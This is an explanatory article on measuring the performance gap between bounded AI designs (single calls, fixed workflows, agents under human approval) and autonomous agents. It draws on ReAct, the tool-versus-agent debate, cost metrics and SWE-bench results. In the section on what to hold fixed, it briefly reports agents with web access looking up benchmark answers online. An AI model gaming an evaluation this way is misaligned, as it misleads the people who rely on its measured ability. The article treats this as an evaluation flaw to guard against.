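# Defining and measuring the performance cost of non-agentic AI architectures

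## Bounded designs, autonomous agents and the gap between them

A non-agentic AI architecture runs a language model with limited or no freedom to act on its own. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. It needs ordinary software around it to open files, run commands or work for an hour without help, and the developer of that software chooses how much freedom the model gets. The performance cost of a non-agentic architecture is what its user loses, in tasks solved, money or time, compared with running the same model as an agent. It can be negative, because agents sometimes do worse than simpler designs.

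The *base model* is the trained language model, which stays the same while the design around it varies. (Researchers also use the phrase for a network before fine-tuning.) The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is the software that builds the prompts, offers tools, runs actions and decides when to stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, represents an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. It divides H into six parts: what the model observes, how the software assembles its context, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and the checks on the results. In this notation, a non-agentic architecture changes H but not M.

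### One bug, four designs

Suppose a user of an open-source library reports that its date-reading function crashes on any date without a time zone. The library has several hundred files. One base model can work on the report in four ways.

In a *single call*, the developer pastes the bug report and two or three likely files into a prompt, and the model returns a patch. The model has no tools and gets only one attempt. If the fault is in a file the developer left out, the model cannot look for it.

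In a *fixed workflow*, a program runs a sequence of steps that the developer wrote beforehand. To fix a bug, for example, one model call reads the list of files and picks those likely to contain the bug. Another reads those files and writes ten candidate patches. Ordinary code then runs the test suite on each patch and submits one that passes. The order of the steps stays the same whatever the test results. Anthropic's December 2024 developer guide, *Building effective agents*, defines workflows by these "predefined code paths" and reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process.

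An *agent under approval* picks its own steps. It might search the code for the function's name, open a file, and then write a short script that reproduces the crash. Before each command runs, the scaffold shows it to a person, who allows or refuses it.

An *autonomous agent* does the same without the person. It might patch the function, see two unrelated tests fail, undo the change, trace the fault to a helper function that several modules share, fix that, and stop once the tests pass. Someone may still read the final patch before it goes into the library. Anthropic reported that its coding agent could resolve real bug reports from the description alone, but called human review crucial for checking that a solution fits the wider system.

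The single call, the fixed workflow and the agent under approval are *bounded designs*. The *architectural cost* of a bounded design is the performance lost, or the money and time added, when it replaces the autonomous agent on the same base model. A clean measurement needs a *matched comparison*, in which the experimenter changes the design and keeps the base model, tasks, information, tools and scoring the same.

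### Tool calls and the agent loop

A base model cannot run anything itself. The scaffold lists the available tools in the prompt, with the name and arguments of each, and the model writes a structured request, for example to run a certain test file. The scaffold reads the request, runs the test and adds the output to the text the model receives on its next call. An approval step sits between reading the request and running it, so changing a setting can switch the same agent between requiring approval and running autonomously.

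An agent runs this exchange in a loop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the usual reference for the pattern. At step t the agent has a context c<sub>t</sub> = (o<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>), which records its observations and actions so far, and a policy π(a<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>) that gives the next action. ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in L, called a "thought", does not change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context and so affects later steps. The model reasons, acts, reads the result, and repeats until it issues a "finish" action or reaches a step limit.

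Yao and colleagues tested the loop by removing parts of it. They prompted one frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, with a few worked examples and gave it a simple Wikipedia search tool. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the full loop scored 27.4%, acting without written reasoning 25.7%, and reasoning without any tool 29.4%. On Fever, where the model checks whether a claim is true, the full loop scored 60.9%, acting only 58.9%, and reasoning only 56.3%. The full loop therefore scored two points lower than reasoning only on HotpotQA and almost five points higher on Fever. Sampled HotpotQA transcripts suggest why. Invented facts made up 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of the full loop's. The full loop's failures were mostly reasoning errors (47%), including repeating the same step over and over, and searches that found nothing useful (23%).

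The experiment also includes what amounts to a fixed workflow, which samples 21 reasoning chains and takes the majority answer. It scored 33.4% on HotpotQA, well above the agent, and 60.4% on Fever, about level with the agent. The best results, 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on Fever, came from combining the two methods, using rules in ordinary code to switch a question from one to the other when the first failed or looked unsure. These comparisons are not matched, because only the designs with a tool could read Wikipedia, so the scores mix the effect of the agent's loop with the effect of the extra information.

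*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) raises a further doubt about the source of ReAct's gains. On tasks such as the text-based household game AlfWorld, it traced them to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problem, not to interleaving thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. These findings weaken the case for ReAct as a prompting technique. Current agents use the same loop, but the findings bear less on them because developers now train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the model itself, a shift that Guo and colleagues describe.

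### Three freedoms

The word "agentic" covers three permissions that a developer can grant separately: choosing the next step, acting without approval, and running unattended for a long time. The table shows some combinations for the date bug and related cases.

| Design | Who chooses the next step | Do actions take effect without approval? | Time unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | The person | No; the person applies the patch | One response |
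| Fixed workflow with a reviewed patch | The developer, in advance | Only in a test copy of the code | Until the sequence ends |
| Fixed workflow that merges its own patches every night | The developer, in advance | Yes | Indefinite |
| Agent under approval | The model | No | Until the next request |
| Agent with a ten-minute limit | The model | Yes | Ten minutes |
| Autonomous agent | The model | Yes | Until the model stops |

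The nightly workflow cannot choose its own steps, but it changes the live code with nobody watching. Automated trading is a real example of this. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern mentions Knight Capital and remarks that profitable high-frequency trading firms cannot keep many people in the loop, so losses can mount before anyone works out what has gone wrong. By contrast, the agent under approval may try any approach, but nothing happens until a person agrees. A developer who wants safety from bounded design has to specify whether the danger lies in letting a system choose its own steps or in letting it act without approval.

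Each permission also comes in degrees. In Anthropic's orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model splits the job into subtasks that the developer did not specify in advance, while fixed code handles the rest. Anthropic classifies this as a workflow, but it is partway to an agent because the model chooses some of the steps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) likewise treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on a system's affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. A developer can reduce the affordances or shorten the planning horizon without changing the base model.

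A single figure for the performance gap between agents and non-agents may therefore combine several kinds of loss. Requiring approval mostly adds waiting time and takes up reviewers' attention. A fixed sequence causes failures on tasks whose steps nobody could foresee, and a time limit keeps the system from finishing long tasks.

### Why the size of the gap matters

The size of the gap determines which system a firm buys. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, because agents usually cost more, take longer and can compound their own errors. If a fixed workflow repairs nearly as many bugs as an agent, the firm can choose the workflow, save money and get a predictable system. If the agent repairs twice as many, the firm will probably pay for it and accept less predictable behaviour.

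The larger the performance gap, the harder it is to keep bounded designs in use as a safety precaution. These designs rule out some accidents by construction. For example, a person who reads each command can refuse one that would delete a database, and a workflow with no network access cannot send data anywhere. If such limits prevent a system from completing only two in a hundred of the tasks an autonomous agent can complete, careful developers may adopt them voluntarily, and a regulator could require them in risky settings without much resistance. If the limits rule out half the tasks, developers who keep to them will fall behind those who don't, and a rule requiring them will last only as long as it is enforced.

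The average gap can be misleading. If the gap is close to zero on short, well-defined jobs and very large on open-ended ones, that would be a reason to set limits on the short jobs and use some other protection on the rest. If it changes with each new base model, any rule based on last year's figure would be out of date. And if the loss is mainly time spent waiting for a person, it needs a different remedy, such as fewer and better-placed approvals, than a loss of ability that more time would not fix.

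### Four positions on the size of the gap

The dispute predates the agents it concerns, going back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints the part about "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best based on existing data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it along with its reasons. Since the calculation is the same, the tool's advice should be as good as the agent's action, and the user loses little beyond the time it takes to read the advice and act on it. Karnofsky called such a system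 "extraordinarily useful but far more safe", which implies a small performance gap.

"Existing data" cannot show whether a patch fixes the date bug, because nobody has run the test yet. Karnofsky replied to a similar objection that the tool can recommend what data to collect, and that people can let it skip review for kinds of request that have proved reliable. That is a fair answer when a task needs two or three such requests, but a debugging session may need fifty, and then either the gap grows or the tool gradually turns into an agent.

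Gwern expects a large gap for two reasons. The economic reason is Amdahl's law: if a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading system whose human overseer accounts for half the latency can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The penalty rises as models get faster. If the person and the model each take fifty minutes and a new model needs only five, the person accounts for fifty of the fifty-five minutes, and removing the person's approval step would make the work eleven times as fast. This assumes that the person's time stays constant and that the model cannot do other work while it waits.

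Gwern's other argument concerns intelligence. An agent that takes no actions except to communicate is a tool, so the best agent can always match the best tool, and it will beat the tool wherever acting helps. Choosing what to look at, what to compute and what to try next also improves the agent's answers. Gwern adds that the gap "probably grows" as tasks become harder and more valuable. As Gwern states, the proof holds only if the agent has learned when to stop acting. PaLM in the ReAct loop could have matched the reasoning-only design on HotpotQA by ignoring Wikipedia and answering from memory, but it scored two points lower. The proof therefore shows that an ideal agent does at least as well as the best tool, but an actual agent can do worse.

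*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, relies on the same premise as Gwern's argument. It claims that if a very capable tool is asked for the best plan to reach almost any goal, the plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. That follows only if the agent would do much better than people carrying out the tool's advice, so the post assumes a large performance gap and gives no independent evidence for one.

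Eric Drexler took the opposite view for AI as a whole. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) pictures advanced AI as a growing collection of task-focused services, including the service of developing new services. Drexler claims that this model gives up neither efficiency nor generality, and that a single general agent would add little to it. This implies a gap near zero, but only between a general, self-directed agent and everything else. Drexler counts agents with bounded tasks as services, so an autonomous program that fixes one bug and stops would be one. His claim is compatible with a large gap between that program and a fixed workflow, and it conflicts with Gwern's less than it first seems to.

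Bengio and colleagues take a position in between. They propose a "Scientist AI" made up of a model of the world, which generates theories to explain data, and a component that answers questions with probabilities and pursues no goals. They say it could deliver "many of the benefits" of AI. They argue that generating hypotheses and designing experiments needs no human-like agency, but grant that many tasks people perform do require agency. That implies a performance gap close to zero for research questions and a wide one for work that consists of taking actions, though they quantify neither. The proposal also changes how developers train the model, so part of the performance loss would be an *alignment tax*, the capability given up to make a model safer, rather than a result of the architecture.

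Bengio and colleagues note that anyone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal and continually feeding back the result of each action. ReAct uses the same loop with a different model. A user who found the performance gap large could close much of it with a small amount of code, which is why the proposal also relies on technical guardrails, security around the system and law.

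## How to express the gap as a number

Karnofsky expected a small gap and Gwern a large one, but neither measured it, and the same results can support both views. Suppose a firm runs a fixed workflow and an autonomous agent on the same 100 bug reports, both using the same base model. The workflow solves 60 at $0.50 a run, and the agent solves 75 at $2.00 a run. These prices cover only the model calls, not the cost of people's time checking the work or of any damage the agent does.

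The table lists eight ways to state the gap. The success rate is p and the average cost of a run is c, with the subscript A for the agent and B for the bounded design. S(b) is the highest success rate a design reaches when it spends at most b dollars per task, and b(s) is the least it must spend per task to reach success rate s.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rate | p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub> | 15 points |
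| Ratio of failure rates | (1 − p<sub>B</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>A</sub>) | 40/25 = 1.6 |
| Cost per solved task | c / p for each design | $0.83 for the workflow, $2.67 for the agent |
| Success at equal spending | S<sub>A</sub>(b) − S<sub>B</sub>(b) | 5 points at $2.00, if four workflow runs solve 70 |
| Spending at equal success | b<sub>B</sub>(s) / b<sub>A</sub>(s) | $2.00 against $1.50 at 70 solved |
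| Compute-equivalent gain | C′ / C, where C trained the base model and C′ is the training compute with which the bounded design would match the agent | Needs results from larger models |
| Lag in months | Date the bounded design first reaches s, minus the date the agent did | Needs results from later models |
| pass^k | Chance that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks | Needs repeated runs |

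### Success and failure rates

The 15-point difference is easy to read, but it depends on the mix of tasks. If the firm adds 100 easy bugs that both designs always fix, the difference halves to 7.5 points, although neither design has changed. The ratio of failure rates stays at 1.6 because the easy bugs add no failures. If the firm instead adds 100 bugs that neither design can fix, the difference also falls to 7.5 points, and the ratio falls to 1.12. The ratio is unstable near a perfect score. If the agent solves 99 of 100 tasks and the workflow solves 98, the workflow fails twice as often because of one task.

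Chance also affects the measured gap. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the 95% interval around 15 points would run from about 2 to 28. Using the same tasks for both designs usually narrows it, since both tend to fail on the same hard bugs. Repeated runs also help. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test on 15 simulated customer-service tasks in which only the scaffold's strategy setting changed. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 0.400 to 0.667, a spread of four tasks. The noise from a single trial was about 0.133, or two tasks, so chance could explain much of that spread. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for too often basing a success rate on one run and too rarely stating how many runs they used.

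Two designs can also reach similar totals on different tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score. In the example, the 60 bugs the workflow fixes may all be among the agent's 75, or they may include ten that the agent misses, in which case a firm running both could fix up to 85. Readers can tell these cases apart if a study reports how many tasks both designs solved and how many only one solved.

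### Money

Cost per solved task is ΣC<sub>i</sub> / ΣY<sub>i</sub>, where C<sub>i</sub> is the spending on task i and Y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the design solved it and 0 if not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) specifies that total spending has to include failed attempts, error recovery and review effort. The workflow is clearly better on this measure, at $0.83 per solved task against $2.67.

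*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same idea to a single problem, dividing the expected cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If attempts are independent and succeed with chance R, the user needs 1/R attempts on average to get one success. When R is zero, the cost is infinite. An average over 100 tasks hides such cases. The workflow might fix 60 of the bugs every time at $0.50 per attempt and never fix the other 40. The average would be $0.83 per fixed bug, but a firm that needs one of those 40 fixed could not get it from this workflow at any price.

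The firm should also work out what the extra successes cost. The agent solves 15 more bugs for $150 more, or $10 each, so switching every task to the agent pays only if a fixed bug is worth more than $10. The cost of each extra success can be far above the average cost per success. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) ran several variants of the ReAct loop on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On HotpotQA, a single run of the loop scored 38.3% and used about 24,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per correct answer. Three runs with a vote scored 44.4% and used about 63,000. Each additional correct answer therefore used about 300,000 tokens, though this estimate is rough because the scores varied by several points between repeats.

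If the firm runs the workflow four times on each bug and uses tests to select the best patch, it spends $2.00 per bug, the same as the agent, and solves 70 of the 100 bugs. The gap at equal spending is 5 points. But the workflow loses its price advantage, because $200 for 70 bugs is $2.86 per solved bug. The extra runs add so little because they tend to fail on the same hard bugs, and the tests may pick a wrong patch. If each run had an independent 60% chance of solving every bug, at least one of the four would succeed on about 97 of the 100.

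To compare spending at equal success, note that the firm can also get 70 bugs fixed by sending a random third of the reports to the single-run workflow and the rest to the agent. On average that solves 20 + 50 = 70 and costs $1.50 per task. A firm that won't use the agent pays $2.00 per task for the same result, a third more. Nobody yet knows what the workflow would cost at 75 solved, or whether it can solve that many.

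### Controlling for cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for reporting monetary cost alongside accuracy. It argues that researchers should control for cost even if they care only about finding better designs, because anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a programming system, rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, and to over 30% with a million.

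Kapoor and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They re-ran three published agent systems (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) and compared them with three much simpler baselines. Each agent system runs the model's code against example tests. If the code fails, the system debugs it, explores alternatives or writes a reflection before the next attempt. The "retry" baseline calls the model until the code passes, up to five times. "Warming" does the same while raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failed test. All three baselines are fixed workflows because ordinary code controls when to call a model again.

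Warming was as accurate as the best agent system, within statistical error. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than LDB running on GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. Plain repetition could match the gains that the original papers had credited to planning, reflection and debugging.

This is good evidence against complexity but weaker evidence against autonomy, because LDB, LATS and Reflexion also fix much of the order of steps in advance. The experiment therefore mostly compares elaborate scaffolds with simple ones. HumanEval also suits retrying unusually well, because its problems are short and the software can stop once its code passes the example tests. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection and planning help on harder work such as repairing a real code library.

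They also separate variable costs, which a user pays on every run, from fixed costs, which a developer pays once to design and tune the system. On HotpotQA, they used an automatic search for cheaper prompts to cut the variable cost of a GPT-3.5 system by 53% at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. For the bug-fixing firm, if an engineer's work on the workflow costs $5,500 and the agent needs no such work, the workflow's cost per solved task is ($5,500/N + $0.50) / 0.60 after N tasks. That equals the agent's $2.67 at N = 5,000. A firm with 500 bugs should probably buy the agent, even though the workflow is much cheaper to run.

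Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, applied cost reporting on a larger scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000. For each benchmark they drew a Pareto frontier, the line through the systems that no other system, or mixture of systems, beats on both cost and accuracy. Their main findings on cost were these:

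- The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. The cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven. On average, less than a third of the models tested were on it.
- On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points.
- Higher reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model think for longer, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.
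- Scaffolds written for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose scaffold on the same model, in 9 of 12 runs on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

The leaderboard compares agents with other agents, so none of these figures estimates the performance lost by using a non-agentic architecture. The ninefold price difference isn't a matched comparison either, because the two pairings used different models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) as well as different scaffolds. The leaderboard does show how easily a difference in cost can outweigh a small gap in accuracy. A study that finds a bounded design two points behind but gives no prices leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

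Prices also change. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, and Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens but in only one when they counted dollars. Kapoor and colleagues had earlier recommended dollars for developers choosing a product and more stable measures, such as computing power, for researchers comparing models. Even when both designs use the same base model, a price cut can affect them unequally. An agent that re-reads a long transcript uses mainly input tokens, and Opus 4.1's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. It therefore makes sense for a study to report dollars along with separate counts of input and output tokens, so that readers can recalculate the gap at later prices.

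### Training compute and months

Fifteen points on one benchmark may be a larger improvement than fifteen on another. For a common unit, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*. They meant it for any technique that improves a model after its initial training, including agent scaffolds. The calculation has four steps:

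1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance p* with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ with which a model would reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the firm's workflow needed a base model trained with four times the compute to solve 75 bugs, the performance gap would be a compute-equivalent gain of 4.

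Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments. Their main example of an agent was LATS, which used GPT-3.5 and outperformed GPT-4 on HumanEval, even when GPT-4 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so on those estimates the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS used about 80 times the computation per problem, because it searches up to eight levels deep, with five candidates per level and two model calls per candidate.

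The warming result weakens this estimate as a measure of architectural cost. A simple retry workflow does about as well as LATS on HumanEval, so the figure of 10 compares an agent with a single call, and the gap between the agent and the best bounded design is much smaller. The unit has other weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of about 400 for HotpotQA from only two data points, and they call it very uncertain. They warn that a large value may mean only that extra training compute does little for scores on that benchmark. They also decline to give a value for tasks the bare model cannot do at all, which include some of the tasks for which people most want an agent.

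The *lag in months* expresses the same gap in calendar time. If the agent first solved 75 bugs in January and the workflow, running on newer base models, first solves 75 in July, the workflow lags by six months. A compute-equivalent gain of G converts roughly to ln G / ln g years, where g is the factor by which training compute grows each year. With G = 4 and g = 4, the lag is one year. This conversion assumes that only compute improves models. Better data and training methods also help the workflow catch up, so the observed lag will usually be shorter. The observed lag also depends on when companies release models. Policymakers may find a lag easier to interpret than points, but the agent keeps improving, so a six-month lag does not mean that the gap will close in six months.

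### Succeeding every time

A customer-service system handles the same kind of request thousands of times, and its owner cares whether it succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k runs in a row all succeed. If a design succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. Researchers then average this estimate over tasks. With 6 successes in 8 runs, the estimate for four in a row is 15/70, or 21%. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where a test can identify a successful attempt, as in the four-run workflow.

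In the benchmark, a model plays a customer while an agent handles returns or flight changes under a written policy. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, and about 25% eight times in a row. If every task had the same 61% chance and the runs were independent, only 0.61<sup>8</sup>, or about 2%, would be solved eight times in a row. The actual figure was much higher because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are not. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that when runs share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the prompt, pass^k (the chance that all k runs succeed) is at least as large as the average success rate to the power k. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), where agents reproduce the results of published papers, GPT-4o went from 22% on one attempt to 9% for three in a row, also well above the 1% expected if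 runs were independent.

Requiring a system to succeed on all eight of eight runs (pass^8) can reverse the ranking of two designs. Suppose the firm's workflow always fixes the same 60 of 100 bugs and always fails on the rest, while the agent has a 75% chance of fixing each bug. The agent does better on a single run, but its pass^8 is about 10% (0.75^8), while the workflow's is still 60%. Real systems lie between these extremes, and only repeated runs can show where. Each run must also start from the same state. If an agent alters a live database on its first attempt, its second attempt is a different task and the formula no longer applies.

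### Removing freedom alone, or comparing the best of each kind

Comparing two systems that differ only in whether they can choose their next step measures how much that freedom contributes to performance. Alternatively, a study can compare the best system engineers can build within the limits of a bounded design with the best existing agent. This comparison measures how much performance a firm gives up by choosing a bounded design, or how much an industry would lose if a regulator required one, since the affected developers would redesign their systems.

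The two figures can differ. In the example, the 15-point gap estimates how much the agent's freedom adds, provided the workflow has the same tools and information. The 5-point gap comes closer to comparing the best workflow with the best agent, because running the workflow four times improved its score. But nobody has yet tried other workflows or tried to improve the agent, which might also benefit from a second attempt.

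*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends a similar choice. Testers who want to evaluate the model itself should try it in several scaffolds, since changing the scaffold alone can change which model looks best. They can treat the scaffold as part of the product if the product is what they are evaluating. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that the effect of the scaffold differed between models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and reasoning, and even reversed between difficulty levels. A gap measured on one base model may therefore not hold for another.

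### What to hold fixed

A matched comparison also needs an equal token budget and equal engineering effort for both designs. If the designs differ in either of these, or in tools, information or scoring, the measured gap includes other things:

- If only the agent can run tests, the gap includes the value of running tests, which a workflow could also do.
- If one design has more information, it may only look more capable. The worked examples in a scaffold distributed with τ-bench included actual test questions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team discovered this after paying for the runs and discarded the results. The team also found eight cases in which agents with web access looked up a benchmark's answers online. A single call without tools could not have done that, so such leaks make bounded designs look worse than they are.
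- If the agent may spend more tokens, the gap includes what the bounded design could have gained from more attempts. Equalising the budget is not entirely neutral either, because spending more on a hard task is one of the things an agent is free to do. A study can report the gap both with and without a common limit.
- If engineers spent months on one design and an afternoon on the other, the gap reflects their work. The advantage of purpose-built scaffolds on the leaderboard suggests how large this effect can be. Developers may also have trained the model inside one kind of scaffold, and *DCAS* (2026) reports that scores drop when such a model moves to another.
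- If the scoring process helps one design, the gap is partly an artefact. In Simhadri's study the Reflexion variant, which critiques its own attempts and tries again, stopped as soon as its answer matched the correct one. It scored 46.0% on HotpotQA, the highest of the five variants, but a deployed system has no answer key, so its real accuracy would be lower.

Scoring can also treat very different failures as equal. A web agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card number both get zero. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that researchers record, for every trial, the model, prompts, tools, memory, checks, recovery rules, budget, software versions and when a person steps in. Readers can then at least see which of these differed between the two designs.

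### A ladder of scaffolds

Comparing one workflow with one agent does not measure the designs between them. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting scores for a ladder of scaffold strengths instead of a single number. From weakest to strongest, the rungs are an open instruction, a broad prompt, a list of skills, an executable "skill card" and a scripted pipeline. An open instruction tests whether the agent can discover a method, and a heavy scaffold tests whether it can carry one out and adapt it. Both are worth knowing, but readers cannot tell from a single score which one it measures.

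Their own experiment covers part of this ladder. Over ten rounds, an agent picked 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000, saw how well a small vision-language model did after training on them, and revised its choice. With only an open instruction, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) reached an average score of 33.7. It averaged 33.8 with an optional list of strategies and 33.6 with an optional list of research papers. Requiring the agent to justify every change with evidence lowered the average to 32.9, while requiring it to adapt a published method each time raised it to 34.0 and produced the best single result, 34.9.

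More constraint helped in one case and hurt in another, but the differences are small. Sessions under the best scaffold alone ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, so the order of the rungs is uncertain. Even the strictest condition let the agent choose the method and write the code, so the experiment did not test the scripted pipeline at the end of the ladder.

Applying the ladder to architectural cost would show which restrictions reduce performance. The firm knows that its agent fixes 75 bugs and its workflow 60, but not whether the loss comes from setting the order of the steps in advance or from allowing no second attempt after a failed test. An intermediate design, which follows the workflow's steps but may go back once when the tests fail, would help separate the two causes. If it fixed 73, the firm could keep nearly all of the workflow's predictability and fix only two fewer bugs than the agent.

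## Software repair benchmarks: fixed pipelines against agents

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, collects problems like the date bug in the first section. Each problem pairs a real issue report from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, with the Python repository it concerns. The system under test must change the code to resolve the issue, without access to the unit tests that check the fix.

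Most comparisons use one of two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 self-contained problems, mainly bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that human developers screened. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented Verified as more reliable than the original, whose faults included vague issue reports and tests that rejected correct solutions.

SWE-bench grades only the final patch, so a single model call, a fixed workflow and an agent can all attempt it. Researchers usually call a fixed workflow a pipeline or an "agentless" method.

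### How Agentless repairs a bug

The name comes from Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, who doubted that bug repair needed an autonomous agent. They argued that the agents of the time misused their tools, wandered through 30 or 40 steps and rarely recovered from a wrong turn. Their alternative ran OpenAI's GPT-4o through a fixed sequence:

1. **Find the files.** Ordinary code prints the repository's folders and file names as a tree. GPT-4o reads the tree and the issue report and lists the files most likely to need a change. A separate search ranks pieces of code by how closely their meaning matches the report. The pipeline combines the two lists and keeps three files.
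2. **Find the functions.** GPT-4o sees a skeleton of each file, with the headers of classes and functions but not their bodies, and names the parts worth reading.
3. **Find the lines.** GPT-4o reads those parts in full and names the places to edit. The pipeline runs this step four times and keeps four separate sets of locations.
4. **Write patches.** For each set, the prompt shows the code within ten lines of each location, and GPT-4o writes ten patches. That makes 40 candidates.
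5. **Write a test.** GPT-4o writes 40 scripts that try to reproduce the bug. The pipeline runs them on the unpatched code, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the script that turns up most often.
6. **Choose.** The pipeline runs the project's existing tests on every candidate and keeps the patches that break the fewest. Of these it keeps the ones that pass the reproduction script, or ignores the script if none pass. It then submits the most common surviving patch, treating patches that differ only in spacing or comments as the same.

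Agentless solved 96 of the 300 Lite problems, the most of any open-source system in 2024, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem attempted. The next best, AutoCodeRover-v2, solved 92. Closed commercial systems solved up to 129, but most of their developers released neither the code nor a record of the steps the systems took. SWE-agent, an open-source autonomous agent, also used GPT-4o and solved 55 problems at an average of $2.53 per attempt. The cost per solved problem was therefore $2.19 for Agentless and $13.80 for SWE-agent.

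A single model call did far worse than either the fixed pipeline or the agent. The simplest baseline in the same table finds relevant files by keyword search and pastes them into one prompt. With GPT-4, it solved 8 problems and SWE-agent solved 54, so the performance loss from this early single-call architecture was about 15 percentage points.

### Where the pipeline lost problems

Xia and colleagues also tested the pipeline's parts separately. In 82% of problems, the files selected by the file search included the one that the project's developers later changed. The code they changed was still included in 58% of problems after the function search, and in about half after the line search. Some bugs can be fixed in more than one place, so these figures somewhat overstate the loss. But the fixed order of steps still does harm, because the pipeline can't go back to step 1 and pick another file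 if the functions look wrong at step 2, whereas an agent can.

Choosing the wrong patch caused only 30 of the pipeline's 204 failures. The 40 candidates included a correct patch for 126 problems, and the pipeline submitted a correct one for 96. In the other 174 failures, none of the candidates was correct.

Agentless depended heavily on running tests. Voting alone solved 77 problems, adding the project's existing tests raised that to 81, and adding scripts written to reproduce each bug raised it to 96. These scripts were often wrong. GPT-4o wrote scripts that reproduced the bug for 213 problems, but only 94 of them reported success on the developers' fix.

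Agentless did about as well as the closed-source agents when the issue report gave some clue to the bug's location, but the agents did better when it gave none. Xia and colleagues attribute the agents' advantage to their code-search tools. This pattern fits the view that fixed pipelines lose the most performance on tasks whose steps can't be predicted in advance.

### The same model under different scaffolds

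With GPT-4o, Agentless, a fixed pipeline, did better than some agents and worse than others. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless solved 38.8% of the problems and SWE-agent solved 23.2%. AutoCodeRover-v2, which lets the model search the code over several rounds, solved 38.4%, nearly the same as Agentless. On SWE-bench Lite, Agentless solved 32.0% and MentatBot, a commercial agent, solved 38.0%. Xia and colleagues took the agents' scores from the public leaderboard and the developers' own reports, so the systems differ in budget and prompts as well as design.

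*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on Lite, all running GPT-4o. The best solved 147 problems and the weakest about 102. This 15-point spread came from the scaffold alone and is slightly larger than the gap between Agentless and SWE-agent on the same problems. A difference between one pipeline and one agent may therefore depend more on how well engineers built each system than on the agent's freedom to choose its steps.

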